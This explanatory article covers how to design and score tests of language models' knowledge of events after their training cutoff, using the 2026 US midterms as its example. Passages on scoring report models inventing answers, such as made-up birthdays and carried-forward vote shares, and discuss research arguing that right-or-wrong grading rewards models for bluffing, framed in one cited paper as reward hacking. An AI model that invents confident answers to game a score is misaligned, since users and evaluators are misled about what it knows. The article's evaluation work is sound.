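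| Control | Who won the US Senate election of November 2022 in Ohio? | JD Vance | A refusal to answer |
| Not yet held | Who won the US Senate election of November 2028 in Ohio? | It has not taken place | An invented winner |

The full record for the Ohio winner question would contain the question, the answer, the AP call of 3 November with Jackson's report as its source, the state's certification in early December, and the date the tester last checked.

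Margin questions need a stated tolerance because late ballots move percentages for weeks. In Michigan's Senate race, the tester could accept anything within half a point of Abdul El-Sayed's 7.1-point lead. Turnout questions need a defined base, since the same number of votes is a different percentage of registered voters than of all adults. Asking for the number of votes cast avoids the problem.

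Half of the questions that presuppose a result presuppose the correct one. "By how many points did Pete Ricketts win re-election in Nebraska?" has the same form as the question about Collins, but Ricketts did win, by about six points. If every presupposed result were false, a model that rejected every premise would get full marks. A model with no information about the results cannot correct the false premises and should answer that it does not know.

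An offline model does not know today's date unless someone supplies it, so it cannot tell whether the November 2028 election is still in the future. The tester should give every model the true date, in the same words, for all 100 questions. The Louisiana run-offs would make harder questions about future elections than the 2028 election, but those questions would be out of date within weeks.

### How much can 100 questions show?

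Even a perfectly written set is a small sample. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in that share, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true accuracy lies within about two standard errors of the measured accuracy 95% of the time. For a model that gets half of the 100 questions right, the margin is plus or minus 10 points. The overall score means little, though, because it mixes controls with new results. The 30 winner questions provide most of the information about the midterms, and their margin is 18 points. For the 15 seats that changed party, the margin is 25 points.

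Tossing a coin between the two parties' candidates picks 20 or more of the 30 winners about 5% of the time, so a model that gets 18 right has not clearly beaten a coin toss.

The formula also assumes that each answer is a separate piece of evidence, but results from one election night are correlated because votes in different states move together. This is why the forecaster imagined by Paleka and colleagues does best by betting every answer on one candidate. The final Crystal Ball ratings were wrong in five of the 71 Senate and governor's races, and they underrated the Democrats in all five. A model's knowledge of the results is correlated too. A model trained on text from late November 2026 has probably seen many of them, while a model with a June cutoff has seen none.

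A standard correction for this is to work out how many independent questions the set is worth:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of questions about each election date, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same date, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for answers that are always right or wrong together. All 30 winner questions share a date, so k is 30. Even a ρ of 0.1 makes them equivalent to fewer than eight independent questions and widens the margin from 18 points to 35. With the same ρ, three questions on each of ten election dates would be equivalent to 25 independent questions, with a margin of 20 points.

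Adding questions about the same night therefore helps much less than adding questions about other nights. With ρ at 0.1, no number of questions about 3 November 2026 could give more information than ten independent questions.

### The largest election question set

Repeating questions does not create new evidence either. In the biggest study of this kind, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. They asked each one in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning", which made 12,606 prompts. The team put these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024, at a cost of about $33,500 plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. They collected more than 16 million responses to the same 573 questions, according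 to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where the project began.

Eight of the models were offline, and the other four could search. One of those four came from Perplexity, a search company, and the team connected the other three to Google Search. Cen and colleagues warn that answers from successive days are highly correlated, and sometimes identical, so the error bars in their charts show the spread of the data, not confidence intervals. For a test of accuracy, the evidence comes from at most 573 questions.

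The most useful idea in the design is to separate questions whose answers should change with events from questions whose answers should stay the same. The team wrote 415 of the first kind, such as which candidate voters trust most on the economy, and 158 of the second, such as the date of the election or a candidate's record before 2024. If answers to the second kind shift, the model or its safeguards have probably changed. News is a possible cause when only answers to the first kind shift, at least for a model that can search.

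Offline models' answers shifted abruptly on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. OpenAI switched GPT-4o to a newer version around 2 October, which explains that model's shift on that date. Several Claude and GPT models changed together on 3 September, but Cen and colleagues could not explain that shift or the one on 24 September. They also saw small day-to-day changes in offline models even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A tester should therefore question all models within a short period, record their exact versions, and repeat questions to check how stable the answers are.

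Some questions also became outdated. The original survey covered Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden left the race on 21 July, and two days later the team added questions about Kamala Harris but kept the Biden questions to keep the daily series unbroken.

Many models refused to predict the winner, so the team looked for implicit forecasts. It asked each model to predict how all voters would answer an exit poll question, and how Trump voters, Harris voters and Biden voters would each answer it. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of Trump voters, 50% of Harris voters and 60% of all voters will say that life is getting worse. Leaving Biden aside, all voters must then be an even mixture of the other two groups:

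0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

The model has implicitly forecast a tie. The team solved equations of this kind for each model and each exit poll question.

GPT-4o's forecasts contradicted each other. Its numbers for exit poll questions about education, immigration and climate change implied an electorate that leaned towards Harris, but its numbers for a question about how well the federal government worked implied one that leaned towards Trump. Some forecasts did not fit any electorate. For example, GPT-4o predicted that the share of voters who expected life to improve for the next generation would be lower overall than among each of the three candidates' voters, which is impossible if everyone voted for one of them.

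These contradictions are a reason to ask for the outcome directly and check the answer against a record. An indirect question can get a forecast from a model that declines to give one when asked directly, but the forecast depends on which indirect question the tester picks. Most of the 573 questions, such as which candidate was "most likeable", also have no official answer. The set is better suited to tracking how models talk about an election than to measuring what they know about its result.

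To save money, the team cut off every response after 128 tokens, a fault that is easy to avoid. Many responses from the search-enabled models restated the question first and were cut off before giving an answer, which made those models look more consistent than they were.

### Why a set needs elections from many countries

Including elections in other countries gives a test more dates than a single election night, but models have read less about many of those countries. TiEBe measures how much difference this makes. Almeida and colleagues collected events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries for 22 countries and for the whole world, then had DeepSeek-V3 write questions from the news articles cited on those pages. Of the benchmark's 23,446 question-answer pairs in 13 languages, 17,370 are in English and 6,076 are translations into the language of the country concerned. DeepSeek-V3 also marked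 the answers, and it agreed with a human marker on 88.5% of a sample of 200.

Accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States in 12 of the other countries. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the worst affected. Training cutoffs explain little of this. On events before 2023, which all nine models could have learned, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind, and the largest gap was 40. Accuracy on these earlier events rose with a country's economic output, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly), but had little relation to population.

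A tester who took a US-only result as a measure of how well a model knows recent elections would therefore overrate it.

Control questions about earlier elections in the same country help to separate thin coverage from a cutoff. Suppose a model names 90% of the winners in earlier US elections and 20% in new ones, while for Ethiopia it names 40% and 20%. The 70-point drop for the US is clear evidence of a cutoff, but the Ethiopian scores, which drop by only 20 points, mostly reflect how little the model had learned about that country's elections in the first place.

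The language of a question usually affects accuracy less than the country it covers. For 10 of the 16 countries with translated questions, average accuracy differed by less than 3% between English and the local language. But it fell sharply in Amharic, used for Ethiopia, and in Tok Pisin, used for Papua New Guinea. Qwen2-72B did worse in languages other than English mainly because it declined to answer more often. Asking in English first, and then in the local language, shows whether a model doesn't know the result or has trouble with the language.

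The number of questions per country also matters. TiEBe has 4,242 questions for the United Kingdom but only 118 for Papua New Guinea, and half of those are translations of the other half. The 59 distinct questions give a margin of error of about 13 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 40 points but not one of 10.

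## How are fresh questions produced at scale, and how soon do they go stale?

Checking every question by hand, as Pęzik and colleagues did for LLMLagBench, is slow. The work also has to be repeated, because a question set about the 2026 midterms loses much of its value once new models have been trained on the results. So several research groups have built pipelines that turn the news into questions and can be rerun every day, week or quarter.

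*LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026), from Columbia University, tests how well chatbots search the web, so it needs questions that models cannot answer from memory. The release has about 1,100 questions on news from May to December 2025 and cost about $700 to make, or roughly 63 cents a question.

### From a news event to a finished question

The pipeline starts with Wikipedia's archive of current events, which summarises major news day by day. A national election is almost certain to appear there, but a single US House race may not, so election questions will lean towards prominent contests.

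GPT-4.1 rewrites each summary as a search query, and the Brave search engine looks for articles from a list of about 100 approved news outlets. The search covers the period from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it, which is 31 October to 14 November for the midterms of 3 November 2026. That period includes the AP's election-night call in the Ohio Senate race, but it ends before the lead changed in the Ohio state House race nearly a month after the election, so articles on that race would show the losing candidate ahead. It also misses the certified results and the AP's December call in Minnesota's 1st District. Articles from the first three days include polls and forecasts, which a model could mistake for results.

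The approved outlets are mostly national or international, so local papers that follow state House races are missing. The list includes the AP and Reuters, but also the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The pipeline downloads archived copies of the articles so that other researchers can repeat the work, but an archived election-night story doesn't include corrections the publisher made later.

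GPT-4.1 then checks that each article matches its event, leaving an average of 5.3 articles per event. Zhang and colleagues instruct it to accept any article that reports "roughly the same event". That standard works for a court ruling, but a single Wikipedia entry for the midterms could end up with articles about dozens of races at different stages of the count.

Next, GPT-5.1 drafts several questions from each group of articles and picks the best, or skips the event if none is good enough. A question must make sense to someone who hasn't seen the articles, have one short answer, and require facts from more than one article. The last rule is risky for elections. Stories from 4 November and 12 November can give different seat totals, each correct when published, and a question that combines them may have an answer that was never true.

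The instructions also rule out facts that are likely to change and questions that someone could answer from knowledge available before April 2025. One of the bad examples, from Jamaica's general election of September 2025, is a question about what the hourly minimum wage would be in US dollars if Andrew Holness kept a promise to double it. Anyone who knew the old wage and the exchange rate could work out the answer without hearing any election news. For the midterms, a tester would have to move the April 2025 cutoff to June 2026. The drafting model could not enforce the new cutoff reliably, because its training text may end too early to show what was public by then.

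The pipeline then tests each answer for self-consistency. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles, and the pipeline keeps the question only if the two answers agree. Zhang and colleagues used the same model twice because other models often failed to find the right answer and would have removed many hard questions. The check catches misreadings, but not errors in the articles. Newspapers often reprint the same agency report, so if that report gives a wrong margin, all five articles can repeat it and GPT-5.1 will find the same wrong margin twice. GPT-5.1 also checks each question against a reworded version of the instructions, but this does not test the articles either.

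Finally, one of the authors reviewed the questions, accepting or rejecting each without edits until 200 were accepted. This reviewer rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. A researcher from outside the project judged 100 of the same questions, rejected 19%, and agreed with the first reviewer on 92%. The reviewers checked questions against the guidelines and the source articles, so a review like this would not check election questions against the certified results.

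Flawed questions seem to have had little effect on the overall scores. When six models were tested with search enabled, their accuracy on all 340 test questions was within about 5 points of their accuracy on the 200 reviewed ones.

Questions cost almost nothing to produce without human review. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write and check 2,350 multiple-choice questions from one day's news for $4.21. Human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 200 to be clear, and all 100 answers in another sample matched the source article. But some of the questions do not test recent knowledge. The reviewers rejected "When was George Foreman born?", and one of the paper's example questions is about when Pope Francis had part of a lung removed, which was in 1957. OKBench uses only articles from the past 24 hours, so a run on the morning after the midterms would take its answers from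 partial vote counts.

### Three earlier designs

Every Saturday, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected about 30 multiple-choice questions that journalists had written for the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. Developers could submit their models' answers until the next set appeared. Without internet access, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45% right over the year to June 2023. When Kasai and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", its score fell to 34%, which suggests that it had often picked the most plausible option. About 12% of the questions did not need recent news. One, for example, mentioned the retirement of Internet Explorer but asked when the browser first came out. The questions were cheap and well written, but a general news quiz may include only one or two about an election.

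FreshQA keeps its questions and updates the answers. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) collected 600 questions in four equal groups. Answers in the first group almost never change, those in the second change over several years, those in the third usually change within a year, and questions in the fourth contain a false premise. Each question has a date for its next review, and the team left out any whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. Questions can also change groups. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when the team wrote it, but would leave that group if he married again.

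In April 2023 the best offline model got 46% of FreshQA right under lenient marking and 32% under strict marking, which gave no credit to an answer containing any false or outdated claim. GPT-4 got at most 15% of the fast-changing questions right. Vu and colleagues noted that an old answer can be correct by luck. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was also the latest winner when they wrote the paper, so a model trained in 2021 could name the current winner. Re-election has the same effect. For example, a model whose latest data on Vermont is from 2024 will correctly name Phil Scott as the winner of the 2026 governor's race.

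Daily Oracle turns each day's news into forecasting questions. To build it, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025, *Are LLMs Prescient?*) took six articles a day from five US outlets and had GPT-4, later GPT-4o, write two yes/no and two multiple-choice questions from each. A cheaper model then scored every question from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Keeping only questions with at least 13 of the 14 points left 31,510, covering January 2020 to December 2024. When four people applied the same criteria to 60 questions, the model's decision matched their average verdict 85% of the time, though the four often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.26).

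Over those five years, average accuracy fell from 65% to 51% on yes/no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and from 58% to 52% on questions with four options. Several models declined faster after their training cutoff. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% a year before its cutoff and almost 19% a year after it. Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, which pushed two of Mistral's models below what guessing would score.

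Accuracy also fell for most models when they could read the article containing the answer, although scores in that setting were around 90%. Dai and colleagues think the models' knowledge of the world and its vocabulary had become outdated. Another possibility is that the later questions were harder. The team switched to a different question writer after September 2024, so question quality may have changed too.

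### Old questions flatter new models

All three designs predate today's models, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But FreshQA's questions are still in use, and Zhang and colleagues used them to show how a fixed set ages. They tested seven models offline on a recent version of FreshQA and on their own 200 reviewed questions about November and December 2025. The table lists five of the seven.

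| Model (offline) | LiveNewsBench | FreshQA, all 600 | FreshQA, 154 fast-changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 74.3% | 46.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.0% | 65.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 70.8% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 61.0% | 40.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro's training text ends in January 2025, so it cannot know about the events behind the LiveNewsBench questions. A tester who saw only the FreshQA column might still conclude that the model knows most current events.

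GPT-5.2's overall score on FreshQA is high partly because the test, by design, includes many questions whose answers rarely or never change. The model got about 81% of the questions right when the 154 fast-changing ones are excluded. Its 47% on the fast-changing questions is more surprising for a test of current knowledge. Some of those answers had probably stayed the same since the model was trained. The questions have also been public since 2023, so models may have seen them along with their answers. The table doesn't show how much either factor contributed to the score.

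The LiveNewsBench scores are well above zero, although the questions have no answer options to choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that the models had worked out some of the correct offline answers from general knowledge. For example, GPT-5.2 and several others correctly named the CIA as the agency that struck a Venezuelan dock, probably because of its long history of covert operations abroad. The guessing baseline for fresh news can therefore be around 20%, even with short written answers. It is lower for more obscure subjects. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) asks about recent, little-known facts, and offline accuracy there is below 2%.

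### When the answer key becomes wrong

A fixed question set can also go stale because the correct answers change after it is written. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured this in five widely used question sets. They used a language model to pick out questions whose factual answers can change, then a search pipeline to look up the current answers on 18 and 19 July 2025. SelfAware, a set from 2023, still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

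The paper defines three measures, all calculated on the time-sensitive questions only:

- Dataset drift score: the share of questions whose answer key differs from the current fact.
- Evaluation misleading rate: the share for which a model gives the current fact and the key marks it wrong.
- Temporal alignment gap: the share of a model's answers that match current facts, minus the share that match the key.

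Suppose a tester had written 30 undated questions on 5 December 2026, one for each seat in the midterm set, such as "Who holds JD Vance's former Senate seat?" Only six of the 30 winners already held the office, so by the end of January 2027, when the others have taken over, 24 of the 30 answers in the key will be wrong, a drift score of 80%. A model that knows all the new office-holders would match current facts on every question but the key on only 20%, giving it a misleading rate of 80% and an alignment gap of plus 80 points. A model that still names the December office-holders would score 100% against the key. Adding "on 5 December 2026" to each question keeps the key correct.

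Jiang and colleagues found drift scores from 24% to 64%. The drift score is the share of a set's time-sensitive questions that have an outdated answer key. Time-sensitive questions are a minority in every set, and multiplying their share of the set by the drift score gives the share of all questions with an outdated key.

| Question set | Year | Time-sensitive | Of these, outdated | Outdated share of whole set |
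|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Across the eight models in the study, the misleading rate ranged from 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, on Natural Questions. The alignment gap was positive in 70% of cases, so the models' answers usually agreed more with current facts than with the answer key.

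The drift scores are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the looked-up answers, they judged about 90% to be accurate, and each wrong one can make a correct answer in the key look outdated. BoolQ's score of 64% is especially doubtful because its questions are yes/no, so the score would mean that the key matches today's facts less often than random guessing does.

BoolQ also includes a short passage with each question, and these passages go out of date too. The alignment gap of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was +2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 points with them, because the old text made the model more likely to give the old answers.

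### What the midterm set measures now and later

Careful dating keeps an answer key correct, but it can't stop models from learning the answers. *FutureBench* (2026), a framework for testing models on information that conflicts with what they know, makes the general point that post-cutoff questions become pre-cutoff for later models. It therefore repeats its offline test for every new model to see which answers that model already knows.

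For the set of 100 midterm questions, the change looks like this:

| Kind of question | Model with a June 2026 cutoff | Model trained on text through 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Winners (30) | Guessing, or admitting ignorance | Recall of widely reported news |
| Margins, vote counts and turnout (10) | Whether the model invents figures | Recall of little-reported details |
| Office-holder on a stated date (10) | Recall for dates up to June 2026, guessing for later ones | Whether the model separates winning from taking office |
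| Questions that presuppose a result (10) | Whether the model accepts a premise it cannot check | Whether it corrects a false premise |
| Previous elections (30) | Recall | Recall |
| Elections not yet held (10) | Whether the model invents results | The same, until those elections take place |

A model with a June cutoff that guessed 30 midterm winners by coin toss would get about 15 right, while a model trained on text through 2027 might get 29. The higher score would show that the newer model had read about the midterms, not that it reasons better or is more honest about what it doesn't know. Two newer models could both score 29 even if one always admits when it doesn't know a result and the other always invents one, because both have learned these results. Telling them apart would require questions about an election held after their training data ends.

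The questions could go stale quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 came out two months after its training cutoff. With the same gap, a model trained on text through the end of December 2026 could come out around the beginning of March 2027. Its training text would cover those last weeks thinly, so it might include who won the Senate but few of the other results. The training text of models with cutoffs in mid-2027 or later will probably include most of the winners. The question set will still postdate the training cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 for as long as the developers offer those versions unchanged.

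Models can also learn from the test itself, which researchers call contamination. If a tester publishes the questions and answers, a later model may learn from them that the margin in Minnesota's 1st District was 317 votes without learning much else about the race. This is more misleading than learning from the news, because a model can do well on the published questions and badly on others of the same kind.

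*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four publicly available models for contamination by giving them a few questions from a test and letting them continue the text. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, with their reference solutions, and 85% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science quiz, with their answers. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and zero. Contamination therefore depends heavily on how a developer prepares its training data, and a tester can't assume that it affects all models equally.

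### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to date each version of a question set and keep the old ones. The FreshLLMs code page lists a new version of FreshQA almost every week from February to October 2024. Li and colleagues label each OKBench set with the model that wrote it, that model's settings, the date and a random code, and ask users to publish the set they used. *FutureBench* recommends also saving the prompts, the models' answers and the marks. Dated versions let others repeat a test, but scores on two versions are not directly comparable, because the questions or answers differ.

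Another remedy is to recompute the answers when the test is run. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a short program that visits a website and extracts the current answer. A program that reads the Senate's list of members would keep the answer to "Who holds this seat?" up to date through January 2027. But two models tested on different days may be graded against different answers, and a program can fail when the website changes its layout.

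A benchmark can stay fresh by replacing some of its questions at regular intervals. LiveBench, a general test of language models, replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, so the whole set changes in about six months, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) plans yearly updates because new questions are expensive and suitable fresh facts are scarce. Each update will remove the questions that most of the strongest models answer correctly offline. In an election set, this would remove questions like "Which party won the Senate?" first and leave the obscure races, so the next model could score lower even if it knew more.

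*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) argues that constantly renewing questions makes it impossible to track progress over time. Examiners in educational testing partly solve this problem by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in successive versions of an exam. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends the same for language models. Suppose one model scores 60% on the spring version of a set and another scores 50% on the autumn version. If each answered 35 of the 50 shared questions correctly, the rest of the autumn version was probably harder, and the second model is not necessarily worse.

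Anchor items have to stay the same, so they have more time than any other question to leak into training data. Elections that took place before every model's cutoff make the best anchors, because their results could already be in every model's training data. The 30 control questions in the midterm set could serve as anchors. They can show whether two models are equally accurate on past elections, but not whether the questions about new elections are equally easy to guess.

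A tester can also hold questions back. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test, publishes its rankings and a few examples but keeps its test questions private because nobody can undo contamination. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, also recommends keeping some questions in reserve. Outsiders then have to trust questions they can't inspect. The questions also don't stay completely secret, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers. For elections, secrecy protects only the wording of the questions, since newspapers print the answers.

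For the midterms, a tester could keep the 100 questions unchanged as a dated set, publish part of them, and write a new set for each later election, such as France's presidential election in spring 2027. *FutureBench* advises reporting old and new sets separately, because replacing questions changes both the period covered and the difficulty. Separate reporting keeps these changes from distorting comparisons, but each score is based on fewer questions. If the tester publishes 15 of the 30 winner questions and holds back the rest, the score on each half is less precise than a score on all 30.

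## How should answers be scored when a model can decline or guess?

Tests differ in how they score right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and the choice of scoring can reverse the ranking of two models. Some right answers will be guesses, and the tester has to estimate how many.

### Three grades instead of two

Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so an admission of ignorance scores the same as an invented winner. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, separates the two. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a version of ChatGPT compare each response with a reference answer and give it one of three grades:

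- Correct: the response contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect: some part of the response contradicts the reference answer, even if the model hedges.
- Not attempted: the response leaves out some or all of the reference answer but contradicts none of it.

Under these rules, responses to "Who won the special US Senate election of 3 November 2026 in Ohio?" would get the following grades.

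| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Sherrod Brown | Correct |
| Probably Sherrod Brown, but I'm not certain | Correct |
| Either Sherrod Brown or Jon Husted | Incorrect |
| Jon Husted | Incorrect |
| I don't know who won, but Jon Husted held the seat before the vote | Not attempted |

A hedged guess gets the same grade as a confident answer. Distinguishing them requires a measure such as the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with outcomes.

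### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two models take a 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 30 right. Model B answers 20, gets 15 right and declines the other 80. The last three rows of the table give one point for a right answer and nothing for declining, and subtract a penalty for each wrong answer.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 15% |
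| Accuracy on attempted answers | 30% | 75% |
| F-score | 30% | 25% |
| Points with a penalty of 1 | −40 | +10 |
| Points with a penalty of 3 | −180 | 0 |
| Points with a penalty of 9 | −600 | −30 |

Plain accuracy puts A far ahead, although 70 of its answers are false. Accuracy on attempted answers ranks B higher, but it can reward excessive declining, because a model that answered one question correctly and declined 99 would score 100%.

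The F-score is an attempt at a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy on attempted answers, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. With c right answers, i wrong ones and n declined, it works out as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score still rewards guessing whenever a model has at least an even chance of being right. The threshold is usually much lower. Answering one more question, with probability q of being right, gives a higher expected F-score than declining it if q is greater than c/(2c + 2i + n + 1), where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and declined answers so far. This is roughly half the current F-score. Model B, with an F-score of 25%, would gain on average from any guess with more than about a 12% chance of being right.

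A fixed penalty closes this loophole. If a model has probability q of being right and a wrong answer costs p points, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q)p

Declining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is positive, which means when

q > p/(1 + p)

If wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Plain accuracy has a penalty of 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

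The rule also explains the table. If A and B know the same things, A guessed on the 80 questions that B declined and got 15 right, or about 19%. Guessing at that success rate raises the score only if the penalty is below 0.23, so A ranks above B for smaller penalties and below B for larger ones.

Real models show the same reversal. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions, getting 38.2% of the full set right and 60.8% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-4o leads on accuracy and F-score, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.38. With a penalty of 9, all eight models that Wei and colleagues tested scored below zero.

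For the midterms, a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer is too weak, because a model that guesses at random between the two main candidates breaks even on average. A larger penalty deters random guessing but not well-informed forecasting. A model that repeated the final Crystal Ball ratings on the 30 winner questions would get 26 right and 4 wrong, and would still earn 14 points with a penalty of 3.

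### Does ordinary grading teach models to bluff?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scoring answers only as right or wrong rewards models for guessing when they are unsure. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

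The first of the argument's two parts concerns the main stage of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Vote margins in House races are similarly hard to work out, though the winners are much easier to guess.

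The second stage of the argument is about why later training does not remove the habit. When a test gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" always scores 0, while any answer with some chance of being right has an expected score above 0, so a model gets the best expected score by never declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers who tune their models to do well on these tests end up favouring models that guess.

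Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. This penalty follows from the threshold rule above. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.) They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, since a few specialised tests for invented answers would have little influence while dozens of others reward them. They also want the threshold stated openly. If it were hidden, whether a model that often declines outscores one that often guesses would depend on a number that neither was given.

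The proof about scores is sound, but the claim that benchmarks cause the behaviour needs empirical evidence. Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis gives two causes, lack of knowledge and the reward for answering, but doesn't measure them separately. It proposes an experiment that compares obscure questions that have real answers with questions that have none.

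The SimpleQA results suggest that benchmarks are only part of the cause. Claude 3 Haiku declined 75% of the questions and GPT-4o mini declined 0.9%. Their developers face the same public leaderboards, so differences in how each company trains its models must matter a great deal. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a more direct way that scoring shapes behaviour. Some researchers use GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to train models as well as to test them. The training reward is zero for any response without the right number, so the model is never rewarded for declining.

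Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce invented answers but argues that they would make chatbots worse to use. This objection matters less for a test of post-cutoff elections than for a company's product, because "I don't know" is the right response from a model that has never seen the results.

Testers have also started to use penalties, with and without telling the model. *I-CALM* (2026) studies incentives for declining without changing the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 80%, but doesn't tell the products about the penalty, in order to measure their default behavior. A tester could ask the midterm questions without mentioning a threshold, then ask them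 again with a stated threshold of 75%. The first run is closer to ordinary use, because chatbot users don't state a threshold.

### Right answers without knowledge

Penalizing wrong answers discourages guessing, but it doesn't identify which right answers were guesses. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, gives an example in *The Predictability Of Global Events* (2023). It asked several commercial models "Who won the 2023 presidential election in Turkey?" almost a day before polls opened for the run-off of 28 May. Most refused or offered links to news coverage. One replied every time with only the name of the sitting president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

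Another model gave a different answer on each of three attempts. It first reported that Erdoğan had won the run-off with 52.5% of the vote, then that the run-off was still to come and too close to call, and finally that he had won with 53.4%. Erdoğan went on to win with 52.14%. GDELT Project traced the model's figures to his earlier results, 51.79% in 2014 and 52.59% in 2018, which the model seemed to have carried forward.

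If GDELT had asked the question a week later, the first response would have looked like knowledge, and a tester who accepted any vote share within half a point would have marked 52.5% as correct. Testers can expose such a guess by asking before the vote, when nobody can know the result, and by asking repeatedly to see whether the answer is stable. Repetition alone is a weaker test because a model can guess consistently, as the one that always replied "Erdoğan" did.

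A question's wording can make its answer easier to guess. A LiveNewsBench question about the strike on a Venezuelan dock asked which "U.S. agency" had carried it out. That phrase rules out the armed forces and leaves the CIA as the obvious candidate. "Who carried out the strike?" would have been harder. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of inference by reading the correct offline answers, which is practical when a model gets only 20 to 40 questions right.

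### Correcting for guesses

A standard correction estimates how much of a score comes from knowledge. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a success rate of g. Its accuracy is then

a = k + (1 − k)g

and solving for k gives

k = (a − g)/(1 − g)

If a model gets 60% of two-candidate races right, and a coin toss would get g = 50%, then k = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. When the model answers every question, k equals its average score if each correct answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses g/(1 − g) points, which is 1 point when g is 50%.

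The corrected score depends heavily on what counts as guessing. Suppose a model answers all 30 winner questions in the midterm set and gets 12 of the 15 flipped seats right (80%) and 14 of the 15 seats that the Republicans held (93%). The table shows both scores corrected with three different baselines.

| Baseline | g, flipped seats | k, flipped seats | g, held seats | k, held seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
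| Coin toss between the two main candidates | 50% | 60% | 50% | 87% |
| Current office-holder | 0% | 80% | 40% | 89% |
| Final Crystal Ball rating | 73% | 25% | 100% | Undefined |

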